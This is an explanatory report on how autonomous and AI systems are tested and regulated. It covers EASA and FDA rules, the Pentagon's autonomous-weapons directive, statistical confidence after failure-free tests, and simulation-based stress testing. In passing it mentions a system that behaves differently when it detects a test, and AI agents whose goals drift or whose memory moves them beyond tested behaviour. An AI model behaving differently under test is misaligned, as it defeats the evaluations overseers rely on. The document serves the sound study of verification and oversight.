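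EASA published its first proposed rules on AI (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation. Such proposals are not binding until the agency adopts a final text. They build on guidance from 2024 that covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. That guidance would not cover a drone that chooses its own landing spot without supervision.

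The industry is writing a companion to DO-178C for learned components, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Work began in 2019, the target date has slipped several times, and the standard was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The first edition focuses on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, and on models whose parameters stay fixed once the aircraft is in service. Where no accepted standard exists, a maker has to agree with the authority case by case on what evidence is needed, though a runtime monitor can reduce how much the maker must prove about the network itself.

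### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical regulators also match the evidence to the possible harm. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, has three classes, and the strictest covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. But a regulator can often try a medical AI system on a sample of the patients it is meant for, a kind of test that aviation authorities can't run.

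In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and reports a result without a doctor's interpretation. The company had tried it on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Among the 819 with complete results, it detected 87 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those without. The targets, set in advance, were 85 and 82.5 per cent. A trial with a few hundred patients can easily measure error rates of about one in ten, but not a rate of one in a billion.

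Retraining makes these results less useful, because they describe the old version. A maker normally needs a new FDA review before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan for an AI device should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

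Suppose the maker of an eye-screening device expects to adapt it to two more cameras. In its plan, the maker might promise to test each retrained version on 1,000 new patients per camera. Each version would have to detect at least 87 per cent of diseased eyes and clear at least 90 per cent of healthy ones, with no loss of accuracy on the original camera. If the FDA accepts the plan and a new version meets these conditions, the maker can release it without another application. If the maker later wants the device to detect glaucoma, it must apply again, because the plan does not cover that new use.

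The FDA thus examines the procedure once and relies on the maker to follow it, much as the Netherlands has proposed for cars. This is faster, because the maker can correct a weakness without waiting for another review. The danger is that a bad version will eventually pass under a flexible procedure. A network that falls just short of the target might have a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests ten such versions on separate groups of patients, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If the maker instead tests every version on the same patients, the engineers gradually adapt the network to those patients. A sound plan limits the number of attempts and keeps the test data away from the people who train the network.

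### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules for weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 text requires several kinds of test:

- realistic trials against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, with an analysis of any behaviour that nobody anticipated;
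- repeated tests of whether the weapon can withstand cyber attacks;
- for weapons that use AI, a test of whether engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data;
- after the first operational trials, tests of every later change, to make sure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

The last rule resembles the testing of finite-state machines. When a change creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's test director can order separate tests of that state. If the change affects which states can follow which, the whole weapon may have to repeat its operational trials.

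The directive requires "sufficient confidence", in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack could do, rather than a fixed limit such as one failure in a billion hours. A fixed rate would be hard to interpret because an enemy, unlike the wind, searches for a drone's weakest point. A failure rate measured on a test range may stop being valid once the enemy finds a decoy that works. The directive also states that minimising failures doesn't mean never attacking a target.

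Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and that there is a plan for testing. Before the weapon enters service, a similar group checks the test results, the operators' training, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring. The weapon must also be able to break off an attack, or get the operator's input, if it can't finish within the intended time and area. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

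Whether a weapon needs senior review therefore depends largely on whether it counts as autonomous. If an operator selects four tanks and the missile attacks only those, the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target isn't a specific group. Some defensive systems are also exempt, such as supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a crewed ship. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* questions whether these categories are precise enough for new platforms and new kinds of target group.

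AI that plans an attack without firing anything is harder still to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security.

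Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress, but doesn't describe what human judgement would involve.

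### Eight assumptions that AI agents strain

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational data and present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. To examine what such testing can achieve, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents and identified the assumptions about the tested system behind each one. They found eight assumptions in total and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

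The first is that testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and try a few examples from each. Suppose an agent that allocates forces proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both belong to the class "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples that class may try only the harmless one. Better classes would help, but the agent can combine units, tools and data in more ways than anyone can list.

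Testers also assume that evidence remains valid until someone declares a change to the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval force. It keeps its memory from one watch to the next, including its own past inferences, which the relieving officer can't distinguish from observations. After a month, its behaviour may depend on thousands of remembered items that didn't exist during the tests. The software version is the same, so nothing triggers new tests. An FDA plan for approved changes wouldn't help, because nobody decides to make this change. Directive 3000.09 goes somewhat further by requiring monitoring of a weapon's data inputs and use as well as its design, but a system that only informs commanders may not count as a weapon.

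A third assumption is that the objective stays fixed during the test. An agent coordinating several levels of command may change its priorities appropriately, in response to new intelligence, or mistakenly, because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent. The resulting orders can be identical, so a test oracle that examines only the orders can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers have proposed measures of such drift, but none is standard.

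The remaining assumptions are that testers can specify the inputs, that the set of connected tools stays the same, that repeated trials are comparable, that tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole, and that a human operator can supervise the system effectively. The first four are familiar problems for engineers of any large system, but agents make them worse by choosing their own sources, adding tools and passing work to other agents in ordinary language.

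Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already deal with some of them. They conclude that the tests can still produce sound evidence about the tested system, but that this evidence no longer applies by default to the system in service.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for British defence that cover systems using machine learning and include a way to examine such arguments. Reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. Suppose a maker claims that its drone recognises children because it did so in 9,980 of 10,000 test pictures. A film of the drone failing to recognise children in ordinary use would be evidence that the claim is false. If reviewers found that every picture was taken in July, the claim might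 still be true, but the test would be a weaker reason to believe it. The maker has to answer both kinds of objection, often with more evidence, before relying on the claim.

For doubts that no test can settle before release, Richard and colleagues recommend that evidence expire under stated conditions and that a named person be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, approval might lapse after 90 days or when the agent gains a new tool. Deciding whether to use a system therefore continues after release and depends on somebody monitoring the system in service.

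Monitoring after deployment can't be taken for granted. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff about the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

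## How much confidence does a run of passed tests give?

A tester sends the parcel drone 100 orders from strangers, and it refuses every one. The drone might never obey a stranger, or it might obey one order in 50, in which case it would still pass all 100 tests about 13 per cent of the time. The tester can't tell which is true, but can calculate how high the error rate could plausibly be. This calculation works well for failures that happen once in hundreds or thousands of trials, but for road deaths or the loss of an airliner it requires more testing than anyone can do before release.

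### The limit after a clean run

Let p be the probability that the drone wrongly obeys a single order. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability of n correct refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as their upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

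The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 100 refusals, the limit is 2.95 per cent, or about one stranger in 34. The limit falls to 1 per cent after 300 refusals and to 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

The tester can then claim "95 per cent confidence" that the drone's error rate is below the limit. This means that a drone with an error rate at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that this drone has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the test.

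The same formula applies to cars and aircraft. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no worse. Airliners may have at most one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. Supporting that claim would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

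If one test fails, the tester has to count the probability of exactly one failure as well as the probability of none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, so p is about 4.74/n.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed with no failures | Testing needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| The drone obeys at most 2.95% of strangers' orders | 100 orders | 159 orders |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
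| At most one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

The tester must choose between these plans in advance. If a tester plans 100 orders, sees one failure and only then adds another 59, the drone gets two chances to pass. A drone that obeys 2.95 per cent of strangers would pass 7.6 per cent of the time under this procedure, instead of 5 per cent.

The table also assumes that nobody repairs the system after it fails. In practice, the maker would almost certainly fix a fatal fault, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign could make the earlier data obsolete. The maker would then need a new run of 275 million miles instead of the extra 160 million.

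### Why very rare failures are out of reach

In 1993, two papers examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before its first failure. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

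Makers normally repair faults as they find them, so the failure rate falls during testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli of NASA tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal. At ten inputs a second, the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

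Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In the tests of one command-and-control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A better model can't solve this problem, because the failure data contain too little information.

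A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. According to Littlewood and Strigini, failure data can give confidence in a repair only after the repaired program has run for a long time without failing.

Another idea is to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. Engineers could then multiply the versions' failure rates, as they do for two redundant pumps, but only if the versions fail independently. They may not, because two teams may well misread the same requirement in the same way. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates.

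Butler and Finelli prove that watching a system for failures can't confirm extremely low failure rates in any practical time. They don't prove that the system is unreliable, and they identify an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. This exception doesn't cover the software that decides when to open a drone's emergency parachute. The parachute would rarely have to open, but the software reads its sensors many times a second, and each reading is an opportunity for error.

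Littlewood and Strigini conclude more broadly that combining test results with other kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can confirm, but not by enough for the most critical software. This is more a judgement about the methods of their time than a theorem. They still consider the reliability targets for such software meaningful. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement for one system among many.

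Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A maker who only follows a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### How many miles for a self-driving car

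In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to cars. They imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour and asked how long the fleet would have to drive to support each of three claims.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
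| No worse than human drivers, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million miles, or 12.5 years | 3.9 million miles, or 2 months | 1.6 million miles, or 1 month |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years | 125 million miles, or 5.7 years | 51 million miles, or 2.3 years |
| Better than human drivers, if the fleet's true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles, or 500 years | 161 million miles, or 7.3 years | 65 million miles, or 3 years |

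The mileage in the last row is so high because random variation can easily hide a 20 per cent difference. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better fleet about 99. Even then, the fleet would have only an 80 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. A fleet only 5 per cent better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock therefore show that a test fleet of realistic size can't establish before release, from its mileage alone, that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. Mileage can support more modest claims, since by their figures a fleet with no reported injuries could show in two months that its rate of such injuries is no higher than the human rate. They also note that a regulator could ask for fewer miles if it expected the cars to be better than human drivers and accepted evidence that they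 were at most slightly worse.

However, some of their assumptions make the task look easier than it is. They treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that only just matches human drivers when it is tested may be worse than they are a decade later.

### Four assumptions behind the formula

The limit of 3/n is valid only under certain conditions, and real test campaigns often violate them.

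- The version stays the same. If the maker retrains the drone's learned pilot after 3,000 clean flights, the new pilot has made no flights of its own.
- The tests match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose the drone fails on one windy flight in 100, and only 30 of its 3,000 test flights are windy. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing them all, and the formula then gives a limit of one failure in 1,000 flights. If a fifth of its customers' flights are windy, it will really fail on one flight in 500.
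- The tests are independent. Sending the same sentence from the same stranger 100 times may be little better than sending it once.
- The test oracle is correct. If it overlooks half of the orders that the drone wrongly obeys, the limit after 100 apparent refusals is 5.9 per cent instead of 2.95.

A system that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks the second condition, however carefully the testers choose the flights. In simulation, testers can over-represent dangerous situations and correct for this afterwards (importance sampling), but they need to know the operational profile to make the correction. Even when all four conditions hold, the limit applies only to the total failure rate and does not show which kinds of failure remain unseen.

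### Starting with other evidence

The formula does not account for anything engineers knew before testing. If they have proved that a simple monitor will keep the drone below its ceiling, they have good reason to expect the drone to pass. Bayesian statistics can include this expectation. The engineers state how likely they think each failure rate is before the tests (the prior), then update these probabilities with the results.

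Few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when tests produce no failures, the resulting confidence depends heavily on those probabilities. With conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers need to state much less, perhaps only that they are 90 per cent confident that the drone has met its design goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence after the tests.

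Suppose the drone may break its ceiling on at most one flight in 1,000, and the engineers designed it to do so on no more than one in 10,000. Let p be the required limit, ε the design goal and θ the engineers' confidence that they met the goal. After n clean flights, the lowest confidence they can have that the drone meets the requirement is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

This formula assumes that a drone that missed its goal has a failure rate just above the required limit. That is the worst case for a tester, because a much less reliable drone would probably fail early in testing. The formula also assumes that a drone that met its goal barely met it.

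If the engineers start out 90 per cent confident that the drone is good enough (θ = 90 per cent), the odds are 9 to 1. To reach 95 per cent confidence, the odds must rise to 19 to 1, which takes 830 clean flights. The earlier formula, which leaves out prior evidence, requires 2,995. But if the engineers start out only 10 per cent confident, they need 5,710 clean flights.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question about deaths. They imagined a maker that aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers. If the maker is 90 per cent confident before testing that it has succeeded, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's figure was 275 million. If the maker is only 10 per cent confident before testing, it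 needs 476 million.

Most of the confidence in the favourable case therefore exists before the driving starts. The driving raises it from 90 to 95 per cent, and a maker who started at 95 would not need to drive. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial figure on the record of similar systems. An assessor would find what fraction of systems that passed the same kind of verification later proved free of dangerous faults, then lower that fraction somewhat in case the data are unreliable. Simulated driving without failures could raise the initial figure.

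This evidence is easier to obtain for a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, than for a neural network that interprets camera images. A claim of 90 per cent confidence that a whole car is 100 times safer than human drivers is very strong. The car's maker has an interest in making that claim, so an independent assessor should probably set the figure.

A death during testing removes the advantage of prior confidence. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the conservative method needs 3.88 billion miles, even with 90 per cent confidence at the start. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand needs 1.15 billion. A death would have been extremely unlikely if the car were as safe as its maker believed, so a cautious assessor has to doubt that belief.

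Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version of an autonomous car needs after its predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the first version needed because the first version started with strong evidence about its own design, while the new one has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than the old. The same calculation applies when a maker moves an unchanged car to a new city.

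### When failures come in clusters

A drone's failures may come in clusters. If a cloud wets one of its sensors, the drone may make the same error many times in a row and then work perfectly for weeks. An early fault can also corrupt the software's memory and cause later faults.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such clusters. Let x be the overall probability of failure and λ the probability that a failure follows another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. The probability that n tests all pass is

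(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1).

A drone that wrongly obeys 3 per cent of strangers' orders has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing all 100 tests if its errors are independent. If each error has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, the drone's chance of passing rises to 21 per cent. If that chance is 90 per cent, it passes 71 per cent of the time. At 100 per cent, all the results are the same, so 100 tests provide no more evidence than one.

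Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming test results are independent can make a reliability assessment extremely optimistic. Their method lets assessors state how much they doubt this assumption, then calculates the lowest confidence in the system's reliability that remains. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they extend the method to test runs that include failures and find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless.

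They also find that an assessor needs some minimum confidence in a system before testing starts. Below that level, a long clean run eventually reduces confidence. A very long run without failures has two possible explanations. The system may be reliable, or its failures may come in rare, large clusters that the tests haven't reached. If the assessor began with serious doubts, the second explanation may become the more convincing one as the run gets longer. In some cases, a few failures would have left the assessor more confident than none, perhaps because isolated failures are evidence against clusters.

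Testers can reduce the problem by making their tests less alike. For the drone, they can vary the strangers, wordings, radios and weather, and restart the software between some tests. But restarting hides any fault that builds up over a long flight.

### What the log leaves out

A test log may record that a system failed without recording how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the effect of this omission on a safety monitor that decides whether to let a car's main software proceed or to intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly.

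The missing detail doesn't affect the amount of testing needed until the monitor makes an error, but after a single error it can make a large difference. In one example, the monitor makes an error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to recover the same confidence, while one who knows only that there was an error calculates that about a thousandth as many would be enough.

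The more detailed record leads to the more cautious answer because a sceptic can use the type of error as evidence against the monitor. Suppose the error was a missed danger. A sceptic can argue that a good monitor would almost never miss a danger and would err only by intervening too often, so this monitor is probably not a good one. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, no amount of further testing restores the lost confidence. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor can't see that this argument applies and may believe the result is conservative when it isn't.

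Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative, and they assume that someone has labelled every decision correctly. Correct labelling can be hard. If the monitor brakes and the outcome is safe, an analyst can't tell from the outcome alone whether braking was necessary, and has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done.

### Does counting deaths miss the point?

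Critics of the RAND calculation argue that engineers can learn a great deal from crashes, injuries and near misses long before the cars have driven 275 million miles. Deaths are the rarest result of bad driving, and a car that avoids minor crashes much better than people do will probably avoid fatal ones too. They add that a fixed failure rate describes the technology poorly, because a maker can correct a fault in every car at once or ground the whole fleet. They also argue that while regulators wait for proof, people keep dying in crashes that better cars might have prevented.

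Estimating a self-driving car's death rate from its minor crashes is reasonable, but it depends on the ratio of injuries to deaths, which is unknown for a new kind of driver. Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death. Suppose a self-driving car causes a tenth as many injuries per mile, but each is ten times as likely to be fatal, because the car handles ordinary traffic well but occasionally fails to see a lorry across its path. It would then kill as many people per mile as human drivers do. Measuring the ratio requires observing enough deaths, which is the same difficulty that using minor crashes was meant to avoid.

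Updates don't solve the problem either, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and grounding a fleet limits the harm only after something has gone wrong. The argument about delay is stronger. Kalra and Paddock themselves warn that failing to recognise a safer car could needlessly prolong the risks of human driving. They recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives, and accept that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale. Their calculation shows what a maker can't claim before release, but not whether waiting for that proof would save lives.

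### Evidence from cars already on the road

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, normally with a trained operator ready to take over. The cars had been in 11 crashes between 2009 and 2015. Two of the crashes caused injuries, and none caused a death. A comparison with human drivers suggested that the cars might have fewer crashes that caused only property damage, but they had driven too few miles to compare injuries or deaths.

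Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The fleet passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025.

This is much better evidence than any test track can provide, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. It doesn't settle how the fleet compares on deaths alone, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. The company also collected and analysed the data itself, and the miles combine many versions of the software, so they are better evidence of the service's past safety than of the safety of its next version.

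Above all, Waymo gathered these miles after release, with passengers in the cars and other people on the roads. They can help a regulator decide whether to let the service expand, but they did not exist when the first driverless car set off. The parcel drone's maker would be in the same position. Ten drones making 20 deliveries a day would complete 3,000 flights in 15 days. If none failed, that would bring the limit down to one failure in 1,000, but people on the ground would have been exposed to the risk during those flights.

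## Can simulation and chosen scenarios replace operating experience?

In a simulator, the drone's maker can run thousands of deliveries in dangerous winds without endangering anyone, and can choose the situations instead of waiting for them to occur. This makes faults much easier to find. But if 2 per cent of the simulated flights fail, the real failure rate may still be different. To estimate it, the maker has to know how common each situation is and how closely the simulator matches the world, and most of that information comes from operating experience.

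### From a description to a single run

A scenario is a short sequence of events, such as another car cutting in from the next lane. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list four levels of detail. For a cut-in, they might look like this:

- Functional: "a car cuts in from the next lane", in ordinary language.
- Abstract: the same event in a form that a computer can read, with the lanes, the vehicles and their positions relative to each other.
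- Logical: a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a closing speed of 0 to 10 metres a second.
- Concrete: one value for each quantity, such as a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres a second. A simulator can run this.

Test designers have to decide which quantities to vary in a scenario. For a cut-in, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, vary only the gap and the relative speed when the other car starts to move sideways. These two are enough because they assume that the other car then keeps a constant speed and doesn't react. Real drivers sometimes brake or change their minds, which no run of this scenario will include.

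They then grade each concrete case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. In the example above, it must brake at about v² / (2d) = 36 / 24 = 1.5 metres per second squared. They compare these figures with recorded human braking and leave out cases that need almost no response and cases in which a crash is unavoidable. They test the rest, most densely where the car must brake hardest.

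### Searching for a failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. Testers often confuse the first with the third, but a method that finds failures well may not estimate how often they occur.

Falsification is the search for any input that makes the system break a requirement. Unlike random testing, the search program chooses inputs using a score that falls as the system gets closer to failure, such as the robustness value of a flight log or the smallest distance between two vehicles. Suppose a drone must not fly above 120 metres, and the program varies the strength and timing of gusts. In one flight the drone peaks at 108 metres. The program then delays one gust by a second, and the drone reaches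 114. Both flights pass, but the second has half the margin, so the program keeps that change and tries others like it until a flight goes over 120.

This method works without any knowledge of the drone's software. But the program can settle on a gust pattern that no small change makes worse and miss a very different pattern that is much worse, so a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the drone is safe. Even a search that succeeds tends to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

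The failure may also be absurdly unlikely, such as one that needs a hurricane in a suburban garden. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. A learning program chooses the disturbance at each moment of a simulated run, and its total reward has three parts:

- for each disturbance, the logarithm of its probability, so that unlikely choices cost more;
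- if the run ends safely, a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed a failure;
- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed bonus.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable sequence that ends in failure has the best total. Suppose the drone would be pushed over its ceiling by either five moderate gusts, each with a probability of one in ten, or two violent gusts, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The first sequence has a probability of one in 100,000 and the second one in a million, so the five moderate gusts have the better total.

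Lee and colleagues tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the prototypes as a compiled program, so the researchers couldn't see the program's internal state. Instead, they had the search choose the simulator's random numbers, which also let them replay any encounter exactly.

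Lee and colleagues tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system by searching 100 encounters between two aircraft for near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They found one in 18 of the encounters. Each search tried up to 2,000 variants of its encounter and kept the one with the highest reward, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In two sets of about 6 million and 75 million simulated encounters, another version of the system had about two to four near collisions per 10,000. For the 82 searches that found no near collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

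In several of the cases the search found, the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. Others combined a fast turn with a fast descent, which is very rare in practice. The team reported its findings to the developers. It also built a version of the search that looks for encounters in which a new system fails and an old one doesn't, which a maker could use after retraining its drone.

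Adaptive stress testing has its own bias. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it tends to produce failures no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. For example, if an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, even a perfect driver will hit it, so the manufacturer has nothing to fix. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

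### From simulated crashes to a crash rate

To estimate how often a car will crash, the tester has to combine how often each scenario occurs per mile (f) with the probability of a crash when it does (c).

Crash rate = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once per 10,000 miles, and 2 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins end in a crash. Then

1/10,000 × 2/1,000 = 2/10,000,000,

or two crashes per 10 million miles from that cause. A thousand short simulations have produced an estimate that would take tens of millions of miles to obtain on the road.

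Any error in the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins produces a proportional error in the estimated crash rate. If they really occur once per 2,000 miles, the estimate should be ten such crashes per 10 million miles, not two. Simulating more cut-ins won't correct this error, but it would reduce the uncertainty about how often a cut-in leads to a crash, which is also large. With only two crashes in 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent range for the estimate is about 0.2 to 7 crashes per 10 million miles.

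A tester can get more crashes from the same number of runs by simulating the dangerous cases more often than they occur, then correcting for it. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real traffic, q(x) its probability in the tests, and c(x) the probability that it ends in a crash. The real crash probability is the sum of p(x)c(x) over all cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

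Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the tests, with each crash weighted by p(x)/q(x). Suppose 1 per cent of dangerous cut-ins leave a very short gap, and the tester gives half of the 1,000 simulated cut-ins a gap that short.

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
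| Very short | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 100 | 2 |
| Longer | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Counting crashes without weighting them would give a rate of 10 per cent, which is 50 times too high. The weighted count is again 2 in 1,000, but it now rests on 100 crashes, so the rate for short gaps is much more precise. The second row is the weak point because a single crash at a longer gap would add 1.98 to the weighted count and nearly double the estimate, and 500 runs without a crash can't rule out such crashes.

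If the tester had used a longer gap in only one test in 1,000, a crash in such a test would have counted 990 times. To prevent this, testers draw a fixed share of their runs from the real distribution, which DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* calls a defensive mixture. If half of the runs come from real traffic, no crash can count more than twice. The method also fails if some dangerous case has no chance of appearing in the tests, because weighting cannot correct for a case that is never tested.

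DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, combines the search and the correction. Testers first use a statistical model to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. They then sample heavily near it and calculate an upper limit on the real failure probability. One trial used a simulated quadrotor that, much like the parcel drone, had to stay within a range of heights. The method gave tighter limits than ordinary random testing. DNV adds that any such limit depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions.

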